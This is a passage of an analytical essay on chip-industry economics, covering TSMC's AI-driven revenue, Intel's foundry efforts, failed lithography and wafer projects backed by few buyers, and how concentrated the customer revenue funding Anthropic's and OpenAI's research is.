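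High-performance computing rose from 51 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 35 percent to 21 percent. The computing category overstates TSMC's dependence on AI because it includes personal computers and game consoles. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI data centres, made up a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In January TSMC expected its revenue from accelerators to grow by an average of at least 55 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, and its total revenue by an average of 25 percent a year. At those rates, accelerators would account for more than 40 percent of its revenue by 2029.

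For now, the companies behind this demand can easily afford TSMC's prices. Nvidia had sales of $216 billion in its latest fiscal year and paid TSMC about $23 billion in 2025. A 10 percent price increase would have cost it about 1 percent of its sales. This is good evidence that a few buyers will pay a lot for the best chips while their own customers are spending freely.

### Who loses if the orders stop?

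TSMC carries most of the risk that AI demand will disappoint, because it owns the fabs. If demand falls, Nvidia can order fewer wafers, but TSMC has already paid for its machines. According to Culpium, capital spending in 2024 was more than 33 percent of revenue at TSMC, 15 percent at Google's parent, Alphabet, and 2.5 percent at Nvidia. Depreciation of buildings and equipment made up 45 percent of TSMC's cost of making chips but less than 6 percent of Nvidia's.

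TSMC could have survived a severe drop in revenue in 2025. A 15 percent drop would have cost it about $19 billion, but its operations would still have brought in $54 billion in cash, well above its capital spending. The danger comes from the fabs it is building now and will need to fill around 2028. Forecasts for its 2027 capital spending range from $75 billion to $90 billion, according to 张.

Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be a disaster. In October he still described the shortage as large and couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow. His caution makes sense because TSMC would bear the loss if it built too much, though some analysts think it has been too slow to expand. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has argued that investing too little is riskier than investing too much, but equipment makes up a far smaller share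 of Alphabet's costs than of TSMC's.

Prepayments and guaranteed orders would move some of this risk to the cloud companies. TSMC needs them less while its margins are high, because it can charge more now and keep the extra money in reserve. A foundry with weaker margins would have to ask for commitments before building.

### Intel's search for outside customers

Intel has always had an anchor customer in its own processor business, which used to be enough to fill its fabs and pay for each new process. As fabs became more expensive, sales of its own products could no longer cover the cost, and Intel set out to make chips for other companies as well.

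In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon its planned 14A process if it could not find a significant external customer. Intel was already selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, but it needed to spread the cost of the next process over more wafers. In terms of the fab example, Intel's own orders would fill much of the fab, but less than the 89 percent needed to break even.

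The following month, the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Unlike ASML in 2012, Intel kept the money. The deal gave Intel some time, but $8.9 billion is less than half the price of the $20 billion fab in the example. The government also did not promise to buy any chips, so Intel needed customers as much as before.

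Chip designers had reasons to wait. A company that moves a product to an unproven process risks a late launch and a high share of faulty chips. All of TSMC's customers would benefit from having a second supplier to turn to when TSMC raised prices, but each would prefer that another company went first. Chipmakers faced the same free-riding problem when they funded EUV research.

Intel's position had improved by mid-2026. Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity, according to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. In July it committed to producing 14A chips in volume in 2028. Its sales had risen 25 percent in a year, though it was still losing money, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*.

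On November 18 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, the company's current leading-edge process. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, describes this as a milestone Intel had pursued for years. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that the customer chose an improved version called 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or a date for volume production, so 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, concludes that nobody can yet judge how much revenue the order will bring. On the same day Intel announced a separate agreement with Microsoft, which will use Intel's technology for joining several chips into one package.

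The November order does not meet the condition Intel set in 2025, which concerned 14A, but it does suggest what might bring customers in. 凤凰网's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑* (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin, who says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can't get enough capacity from TSMC for their processors and it makes sense for them to look elsewhere. If he is right, the shortage at TSMC led a customer to take a risk on Intel when the prospect of more competition had not. Intel may then have to prove itself before the shortage ends. Wei has no intention of leaving Intel any business, and TSMC is building 18 or 19 new plants over the next few years.

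### Factories with public money

Governments also help pay for TSMC's factories abroad. The United States has offered up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its factories in Arizona, and Germany has offered up to €5 billion for one in Dresden. The American grants, which TSMC will receive over several years, equal about 16 percent of its capital spending in 2025 alone. They influence where TSMC builds but pay for only a small part of its investment.

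Subsidies can't guarantee a fab enough orders either. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026), TSMC's Arizona plant made a profit of NT$16.1 billion (about $520 million) in 2025 after a loss the year before, while its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip, lost NT$9.8 billion, more than twice its 2024 loss. Both plants received public money, and Kumamoto's shareholders include customers such as Sony and Toyota. New fabs often lose money at first because their equipment costs are high, but both plants started volume production at the end of 2024. Demand from AI companies probably explains much of the difference. The Taiwanese magazine Mirror Media reports that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft have booked all of Arizona's capacity, though TSMC has not confirmed this. In Dresden, TSMC is waiting for carmakers to order more chips before it decides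 when to start production.

Japan is attempting something harder with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. Its eight founding shareholders, including Toyota and Sony, invested ¥7.3 billion. By mid-2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Rapidus had no income from earlier processes and no products of its own to fill a fab, so the state had to pay for almost everything.

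Rapidus plans to begin volume production in 2027, about two years after TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips. It will have to compete on price and reliability with engineers who have had those two years of practice. Japan, like China with EUV, can keep funding the work without a profit because it wants a domestic supply. But Japan's ministries need far too few chips to keep a leading-edge fab busy, so Rapidus still has to win orders from TSMC's current customers.

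## When were a few large buyers not enough?

Abu Dhabi has already tried something like Japan's plan for Rapidus. Its state investment company, Mubadala, owned the foundry GlobalFoundries and spent well over $20 billion on it in ten years, according to *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018). On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7-nanometre process, which would have brought it to the leading edge, and on the two generations planned after it.

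### One fab was too few

The process seems to have been sound. GlobalFoundries' technology chief, Gary Patton, said that technical problems had not caused the decision, although the schedule had slipped. Customers were due to finish their first 7-nanometre designs within months.

GlobalFoundries made too few wafers to spread its research costs widely. It had one leading-edge fab, which could start 60,000 wafers a month. At full capacity, the fab would make 3.6 million wafers in five years, so every $1 billion of research would add about $280 to the cost of each wafer. A rival making four times as many would add only about $70. Each new process took billions of dollars to develop, and customers would not have chosen GlobalFoundries for 7 nanometres unless it also promised 5 and 3 nanometres.

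Shilov and Cutress estimate that another large fab and one or two more processes would have cost Mubadala $10 billion to $15 billion. Mubadala's chief executive had said earlier that year that he wanted to start making money from its investments instead of just accumulating them.

GlobalFoundries said too few customers needed 7-nanometre chips to make the process profitable, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. That was true of its own customers but not of the whole market, since Intel, Samsung and TSMC all carried on. AMD, traditionally GlobalFoundries' main customer, had planned its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC from the beginning. SemiWiki's *GlobalFoundries Pivoting Away Bleeding Edge Technologies* reprints AMD's announcement that it would focus its whole 7-nanometre range there. Final demand was broad, but GlobalFoundries' share of it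 was too small, a problem Intel also faced when it warned in 2025 that it might drop 14A.

Narrow final demand makes the problem much worse, as the US military has found. It bought nearly all the integrated circuits sold in 1962, but half a century later it was struggling to pay for lithography masks. Roll Call's *Darpa Chip Industry's Best Bet* (2011) reports that a set of 30 to 40 masks cost about $3 million. A company that sells 3 million chips can recover that by adding $1 to the price of each. The Defense Department often needed only a few thousand of a specialized chip, and in a run of 3,000, the masks alone add $1,000 to the cost of each chip.

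A DARPA budget document stated that lithography tools and masks had "become unaffordable for low-volume manufacture". DARPA was asking for money to fix the problem, so it had a reason to describe it starkly. It was backing a machine that would need no masks because it would draw patterns directly on the wafer with about a million small electron beams. The military still had plenty of money, but commercial chipmakers had developed a production method that was cheap only in large volumes.

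### The case for larger wafers

The chipmakers that backed 450-millimetre wafers made chips in large volumes. The new wafers would have 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers they were using. Many machines in a fab treat a whole wafer at once, so they would produce more than twice as many chips with little extra effort. Lithography machines would gain less because they print a wafer one small area at a time.

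Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced in 2008 that they would begin pilot tests of 450mm wafers in 2012, according to ABC News' *Industry Ready for 450mm Wafers, Exec Says*. In 2011 they set up the Global 450mm Consortium in Albany, New York, with IBM and GlobalFoundries. Those two had previously seen little advantage in larger wafers, given the cost of switching (HotHardware's *Global Alliance*).

The $4.4 billion that headlines said the five companies were investing in New York also covered a separate IBM-led project on smaller transistors, according to *Semicon giants to develop next-gen tech in New York* (2011). Intel put the commitments to the consortium at $575 million or more. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* later gave a figure of about $825 million over five years, plus $200 million from New York State. The toolmakers were to provide slightly more than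 half of the $825 million.

### "To cut my market size in half"

Toolmakers had paid heavily for the previous change of wafer size. According to George's MIT thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply* (2009), they agreed to pay for developing the 300-millimetre machines while chipmakers paid for testing them. The machines were meant to enter production in 1998, but chipmakers put their plans on hold during the Asian financial crisis. By the time they were ready to buy, the machines were out of date and the toolmakers had to develop them again.

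The analyst G. Dan Hutcheson called the project a boondoggle while it was still under way. He estimated in *The Chip Insider* (Hutcheson, 1998) that toolmakers had already spent $4.4 billion, most of it wasted. The project eventually cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for the change to 200 millimetres. George wrote in 2009 that toolmakers were only beginning to see a return.

The new machines would also have reduced toolmakers' sales. ISMI, an industry research group, expected a 450-millimetre machine to cost 1.3 times as much as its predecessor and produce 2.3 times as many chips. If an older machine cost $10 million, a fab that needed 23 of them could instead buy 10 new ones at $13 million each, and the toolmaker's sales would fall from $230 million to $130 million.

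Large chipmakers replied that cheaper chips would sell in greater numbers. For the toolmaker's revenue to return to $230 million, chip output would have to be 77 percent higher than it would have been with the older wafers (2.3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.77). ISMI expected the larger wafers to cut manufacturing costs by about 32 percent. Even if chipmakers passed on all of that saving, a 77 percent increase in sales would be a lot to expect, and it would restore the toolmaker's revenue but cover none of the development cost.

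Dave Hemker, technology chief at the toolmaker Lam Research, described this as "investing a whole bunch of money to cut my market size in half", though he said he would be fine if he could charge twice as much. *What Happened To 450mm?* (LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, 2014) also reports his complaint that memory chip makers were refusing to switch. Lam would have had to develop one set of machines for them and another for Intel and TSMC.

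A price that suited both sides may have existed. In the example, suppose the old machine costs $6 million to build and the new one $7.8 million:

| | 23 old machines | 10 new machines at $13 million | 10 new machines at $17 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's sales | $230 million | $130 million | $170 million |
| Cost of building them | $138 million | $78 million | $78 million |
| Left for research and profit | $92 million | $52 million | $92 million |
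| Chipmaker's saving | – | $100 million | $60 million |

At any price above $17 million, the toolmaker would have had more money left than before to put towards development. The chipmaker would still have saved money at any price below $23 million.

But toolmakers had little reason to expect such a price. George notes that a handful of chipmakers placed most of the orders and could easily play suppliers off against one another, because the suppliers' machines were similar. The number of buyers was also shrinking. The research firm IC Insights expected at most ten companies ever to use 450-millimetre wafers, according to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. The magazine also reported a forecast of about 20 production lines for the larger wafers in ten years, or 50 at most, compared with 160 for 300-millimetre wafers.

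George compares the toolmakers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. If every toolmaker refused to develop the new machines, they could all go on selling the old ones, but each was tempted to develop the new ones secretly and take the others' customers. The comparison isn't exact, because no single toolmaker could equip a fab, so a company that developed its machine alone would have had nobody to sell it to.

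He concluded that the change would help toolmakers in the long run, because weaker firms would leave the market and the survivors would be more profitable. That may have been correct for the industry as a whole, but a toolmaker that expected to be forced out had no reason to go along with the change.

### The same customers, the same supplier

The 2012 co-investment programme with ASML paid for research on both EUV and 450-millimetre wafers, so the two can be compared unusually directly. TSMC had originally pledged its money for both, but by the end of 2013 ASML had assigned all of TSMC's and Samsung's money to EUV, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2013*. This brought the three customers' pledge for EUV to about €829 million and left Intel as the only one funding ASML's work on 450-millimetre wafers.

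Intel's €553 million for work on 450-millimetre machines came to about €111 million a year, or an eighth of what ASML spent on research in 2013. Intel had also promised to order the machines in advance. ASML still paused the project in November 2013, and in its annual report it attributed the pause to "our customers' decision". It moved the engineers to other projects and began discussing with Intel what else the €553 million could pay for. Much of the work already done was also useful for other machines.

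The consortium carried on for another three years. In January 2014 its general manager was still planning for volume production in 2018 or 2019, according to McLellan's *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (2014). Nikon, whose largest customer was Intel, built a lithography machine for the consortium under a $350 million partnership. Kuroda, Kim and colleagues report that the machine was installed and qualified in 2015 and that they tested it for more than a year (*450mm lithography status for high volume manufacturing*, 2017). By then Albany had more than $700 million worth of 450-millimetre equipment (SUNY Poly, *Governor Cuomo Announces Installation of First-of-its-Kind*).

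The consortium wound down at the end of 2016, when its members decided against an optional second phase. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) quotes Hutcheson as saying the idea was "probably dead for another five to ten years". Nearly ten years later, chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

The backers could have paid much more than they did. Intel's research budget in 2012 alone was $10.1 billion. If chipmakers contributed just under half of the consortium's $825 million, their share and Intel's pledge to ASML totalled about $1.1 billion, less than a tenth of what toolmakers had spent on 300-millimetre machines. Intel, TSMC and Samsung wanted larger wafers, but not enough to pay what the toolmakers would have needed.

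EUV was a better deal for ASML than larger wafers were. An EUV machine sold for about €100 million when the average price of ASML's machines was €25 million, so ASML stood to gain from its customers' success. Memory makers could use EUV too. ASML also needed to persuade only a few suppliers to work on EUV, whereas larger wafers required nearly every toolmaker to redesign its machines at about the same time.

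### GCA: research money without orders

The American company GCA received research money from its customers but few orders. GCA built the first wafer stepper, a type of lithography machine, and dominated the market until the early 1980s. The quality of its machines then collapsed. They halted expensive production lines, and many customers switched to Nikon and Canon. The US audit office, GAO (1990), found that American companies' share of lithography sales fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent by the end of the decade.

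In 1988 the conglomerate General Signal bought GCA for $70 million to $80 million, including its debt, according to the trade news service Tech Monitor. Sematech, a research consortium meant to restore American skill in chip manufacturing, began work the same year. It received $100 million a year from the US government and the same amount from American chipmakers. Hutcheson estimated that Sematech gave GCA $60 million to $80 million over five years, or 6 to 8 percent of Sematech's total budget.

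The research succeeded. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback* (April 1993), many people considered GCA's newest machine better than anything Nikon or Canon could offer. That January, Sematech had used it to make leading-edge chips entirely on American equipment.

However, GCA had sold only a handful of machines to anyone in several years, so Sematech's members can't have bought many. They had some good reasons. GCA had lost several contracts in 1990 because of technical faults, and plant managers remembered its bad machines from 1985. They also worried that GCA would go out of business and leave them without spare parts and repairs, and each chipmaker that refused to buy made this more likely. As with EUV research, each company would have been better off if its rivals had kept the supplier in business.

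General Signal had wanted to sell its chip equipment business since late 1992, but buyers were interested in only two small parts of GCA. General Signal closed GCA in May 1993, according to the online history *FAB / Vol. II*. Sematech's chief executive, William Spencer, said the consortium had never tried to guarantee its suppliers' commercial success.

GCA's customers helped pay to develop a good machine and then bought from its competitors, whereas the military had spent far more on early chipmakers' products than on their research.

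### Losing to ordinary light

Two other projects lost to a method that chipmakers already used. Since the 1980s researchers had expected ordinary lithography to reach its limits, and X-rays seemed a natural replacement because their wavelength is much shorter. IBM bought a synchrotron, a ring-shaped electron accelerator that gives off X-rays, from the British company Oxford Instruments. IBM's X-ray laboratory in East Fishkill, New York, was fully operational by early 1992.

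DARPA also paid for a machine like IBM's, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In Japan, 13 companies, including Toshiba, Canon and Nikon, formed a consortium called Sortec, which had spent $19 million on its own ring by the time Tech Monitor reported on it. In the mid-1990s IBM was discussing a joint X-ray effort with AT&T, Motorola and the defence contractor Loral, according to Tech Monitor's *Why Oxford Instruments is much nearer the day when its synchrotron ship*.

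After running the laboratory for five years, IBM's engineers wrote in Semiconductor Digest that X-rays were still the best option for future manufacturing. In January 1998, IBM was planning to adapt the programme to 300-millimetre wafers, and Mitsubishi was reportedly planning a fab with its own synchrotron (Semiconductor Digest's *Mitsubishi, IBM move on x-ray plans, MEDEA to study IPL* (1998)). But chipmakers never adopted X-rays for volume production, and IBM joined the EUV consortium in 2001.

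X-ray lithography could print very fine features, but its masks were difficult to make. No lens shrank the image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the one on the chip. Meanwhile, ordinary lithography kept improving, so chipmakers no longer had a reason to use a synchrotron as an X-ray source.

The same thing happened to 157-nanometre light, which was supposed to replace 193-nanometre light in about 2007. Ordinary lens glass absorbs the shorter wavelength, so toolmakers had to make lenses from calcium fluoride crystals, which were hard to produce at the necessary quality. In May 2003 Intel dropped the technology and decided to stay with 193 nanometres. The August 2003 article *Lens problems scupper 157nm* blames the lenses. Engineers also had a good alternative, which was to put water between the lens and the wafer so that 193-nanometre machines could print finer features.

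ASML, Nikon and other suppliers had invested billions of dollars in 157-nanometre technology, according to InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*. Other estimates put the machine makers' share in the hundreds of millions. Makers of masks, coatings and inspection equipment had also developed products for it. Intel's decision to skip the technology left all of them with little hope of a market because Intel was such an important customer.

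### Why the projects stopped

| Project | Main backers | Money | End | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA's steppers | Sematech, General Signal | $60–80 million from Sematech | 1993 | Buyers unwilling to commit |
| X-ray lithography | IBM, US defence agencies, Japanese companies | Total uncertain | About 2000 | Better rival method |
| 157-nanometre lithography | Toolmakers, with Intel as expected buyer | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | 2003 | Better rival method, lens problems |
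| 450-millimetre wafers | Intel, TSMC, Samsung, New York State | About $1.7 billion pledged | Paused 2013, consortium closed 2016 | Buyers unwilling to commit |
| GlobalFoundries' 7-nanometre process | Mubadala | Over $20 billion for the whole company | 2018 | Costs too high for its volume |

None of these projects was purely a technical failure. The 157-nanometre lenses came closest, but chipmakers might have persisted with them if 193-nanometre light had not been good enough.

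The two projects that lost to a rival method are weak evidence that having few buyers makes a project fail. Many buyers would also have abandoned X-ray lithography once a cheaper method did the job. But a broad market may have helped ordinary lithography win, because every advanced chipmaker was buying those machines and paying to improve them, while X-ray lithography depended on a few sponsors.

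GCA and the larger wafers show that customers who can afford to fund a supplier may still decide not to, because they doubt that it will survive or want most of the savings for themselves. The same reasons could deter a much larger group of rich customers.

The GlobalFoundries case is more direct evidence of how much demand a supplier needs. But the customers in all five cases sold, or hoped to sell, to a mass market, so these cases show what happens when a supplier has few direct buyers. The military's specialized chips are the only example here with narrow final demand, and the fixed cost of their masks was already a serious problem.

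### Counting the projects that nobody remembers

The three rich customers that backed EUV also wanted larger wafers and didn't get them, so EUV's success doesn't show that three such customers are enough to bring a difficult technology to market. Drawing that conclusion from EUV alone would be survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed.

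Including the failures makes success look less certain, but a success rate can't be calculated from five abandoned projects and a few successes. The failures are in the table because they stopped, and EUV is well known because it succeeded. Many other projects probably ended too early to leave much of a record. A fair estimate would need a list of every project with a few large backers, made before anyone knew the results.

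Some outcomes aren't final. Hutcheson (2025), who is sceptical, reports in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* that a start-up called Substrate has raised $100 million to revive X-ray lithography. In 2005 EUV would also have looked like a failure to many experts.

The result also depends on whether one counts individual technologies or the need they were meant to meet. When toolmakers began developing 193-nanometre machines in the 1990s, the industry was considering seven main successors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing*. They included EUV, 157-nanometre light and an electron-beam method that Nikon supported. Of these three, only EUV reached volume production. But they were competing for the same job, and chipmakers needed only one to work. Intel could drop 157-nanometre light and still get smaller transistors, while the suppliers that had developed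 equipment for it lost much of their investment.

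## How concentrated is the revenue that pays for frontier AI research?

Makers of 157-nanometre equipment spent heavily before they knew whether Intel would buy it, and frontier labs take a similar risk when they order compute. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later.

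### Two customers, then several thousand

Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025. Two customers each supplied 12 percent of it, or about $550 million (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*).

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, thirteen times the figure a year earlier. According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of this revenue, and the five largest together supplied about 25 percent. Their share was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half. Anthropic therefore depends much less on a few direct buyers than TSMC, which gets 78 percent of its revenue from ten customers.

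In the twelve months to September 2026, Anthropic received 74 percent of its revenue, or $26.1 billion, from more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. Among the large customers, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

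These figures imply that the top 250 customers spent between about $10.8 billion and $23.4 billion in nine months, or 30 to 66 percent of the total. The low end is the roughly $8.3 billion spent by the five largest customers plus $10 million, the minimum, for each of the other 245. The high end would require each customer in the middle group to have spent only $1 million and each of the remaining 10,000 only $100,000.

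Most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. It reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, so the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. Total revenue in the third quarter was twelve times the level a year earlier. If both figures cover the same customers, existing ones supplied roughly three quarters of the quarter's revenue. The chip industry, by contrast, grew mostly by finding new buyers. Customers who are still trying out a product can increase their spending ninefold in a year, but few could repeat that many times.

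### Whose money is it?

Anthropic did not name its two largest customers of 2025. 程 cites a report in The Information that some investors suspected they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let users choose between models from several labs. If the investors were right, Anthropic had two very large direct buyers, but the final demand was much broader because the money came from the many programmers and employers who pay for those tools, though mostly from a single profession.

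A few cloud companies also control much of AI developers' access to customers. In 2025, Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales by value through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's and Google's, up from 11 percent in 2023. These sales do not make Amazon and Google large customers in Anthropic's accounts, because the two companies did not use the models themselves. But the cloud companies collect the payments and could promote their own models instead.

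They also keep about 16 cents of every dollar. Anthropic counts the full dollar as revenue and records the 16 cents as a marketing cost. OpenAI has complained to investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. The fees came to $351 million in 2025, so deducting them would have lowered revenue by about 8 percent. The effect in dollars is probably much larger in 2026 because sales have grown so much.

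### Research compute and serving compute

Only the compute a lab uses for research is comparable to a chipmaker's research budget, because the cost of serving customers rises with sales. Published accounts conflict on how Anthropic's compute spending divides between the two. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and another $2.4 billion on serving customers. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), citing the prospectus, gives $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure, including research. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter figure of $9.863 billion from its nine-month figure of $18.808 billion gives the same total.

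Research compute can't cost more than all compute, so the $9.7 billion must include other costs. It may be Anthropic's whole research and development budget, including salaries and shares given to staff. The $2.4 billion for serving customers is 27 percent of the $8.945 billion for all compute, which is consistent with the share of less than a third reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That leaves up to $6.5 billion for research in the first half, or somewhat less if Anthropic also used compute for other purposes.

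Estimates for other labs are even harder to make. When the research group Epoch AI separated research compute from other spending, it found enough data only for Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute.

### How much could the largest customers cover?

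Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. Its five largest customers supplied about $3.6 billion of that, equal to 36 percent of the $9.9 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure.

The comparison with research alone is more favourable to them. If Anthropic divided its compute as it did in the first half, it spent about $7.2 billion on research and $2.6 billion on serving customers. Serving would then have cost about 16 cents per dollar of revenue. The table uses that rate for every customer. It also uses each group's full-year share of revenue as an estimate of its third-quarter share, except for the top five, whose third-quarter share is known.

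| Customers | Revenue in the quarter | Left after the cost of serving them | Share of research compute this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest | $3.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 42% |
| About 250 above $10 million a year | $5.2–11.3 billion | $4.4–9.5 billion | 61–132% |
| More than 11,900 above $100,000 a year | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion | 147% |
| All customers | $17.0 billion | $14.3 billion | 198% |

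At current spending, the five largest customers could not pay for the research, but the 250 largest might be able to. One hundred customers could pay for it if each spent about $85 million a quarter, an eighth of the top five's average. That is about $340 million a year each, and only about 250 customers spend even $10 million.

Including salaries, sales and administration, but not shares given to staff or charitable donations, Anthropic's costs for the quarter were about $14.4 billion, and it made an operating profit of 15 percent. Without its 40 million small customers, it would have lost about $4.4 billion of revenue and saved about $0.7 billion on serving them, leaving it about $1.2 billion short. Investors could cover a gap of that size for years, so several thousand large customers could come close to supporting today's research without a mass market.

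Competition has also begun to lower the prices these customers pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by 47 percent because customers used the models much more.

### Long commitments and short contracts

By early November Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This money will pay for serving customers as well as research. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in those first twelve months.

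Anthropic can't easily get out of these agreements, which totaled at least $518 billion when a draft of its prospectus leaked. 程 reports that for 80 percent of that amount, Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay for the agreed compute whether or not it used it.

At the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue. This was about 1.5 percent of what it had promised to spend, and less than it had earned in the previous three months. Many of its customers can reduce their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to Kahn.

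Anthropic has tried to close this gap by offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. These contracts work like advance orders placed with a chip factory. But their value rose only 28 percent between June and September, more slowly than revenue.

Customers can take their spending elsewhere. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing product. Cursor has built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. If Cursor was one of the two big customers of 2025, one of Anthropic's main sources of revenue was a company looking for a cheaper substitute.

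If its five largest customers had all left before the third quarter, Anthropic would have earned about $3.0 billion less, after savings on serving them. Its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion would have become a loss of about $0.5 billion, which it could easily have afforded.

A general fall in usage would be much worse. If sales dropped to half their third-quarter rate, or $34 billion a year, Anthropic would still owe $69.8 billion for compute and infrastructure and about $18 billion for other costs, leaving it $54 billion short. Its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover that gap for less than three years, and its compute bills would be rising all that time. Its existing commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

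### Money from investors and suppliers

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers were covering the running costs. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those months, mostly because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value.

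Anthropic's outside finance is therefore mainly a reserve for future bills, and that reserve may soon grow. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. At those prices the company would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, less than its compute commitments for the next year.

Campbell Hutcheson (2026; not the chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, given how much Anthropic has in reserve. But investors supplied this money while revenue was growing extraordinarily fast, and they would probably supply much less if growth stopped.

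Suppliers also finance Anthropic, which plans to lease its own data centres through partners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The investment firm InterCapital describes an April 2026 agreement under which Amazon would buy up to $25 billion of Anthropic's shares, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

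So up to a third of the money Anthropic has promised Amazon could come from Amazon itself. Amazon is a supplier buying shares in its customer, whereas ASML's customers bought shares in ASML. Amazon's investment helps Anthropic pay its bills, but Amazon's ability to help also depends partly on demand for AI. If AI sales disappointed, Amazon would have spare data centres and less valuable shares just when Anthropic needed more money.

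Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply its compute, pay to use its models and compete with it. They have several reasons to keep it in business, including the commissions they earn on its sales. But they also need compute for their own models, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first.

### OpenAI's billion users

OpenAI has a much broader customer base. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. InterCapital reports that about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whereas most of OpenAI's comes from consumers.

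This did not make OpenAI's research easier to fund in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so it spent at least $2.70 for every dollar of revenue.

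The two companies were about equally far from covering their costs, although one had hundreds of millions of consumers and the other got a quarter of its revenue from two customers. Both had decided to spend far more than they earned, and investors let them. The breadth of a lab's customer base is therefore a poor guide to whether its revenue covers its research, because a lab with more revenue can choose a larger research programme.

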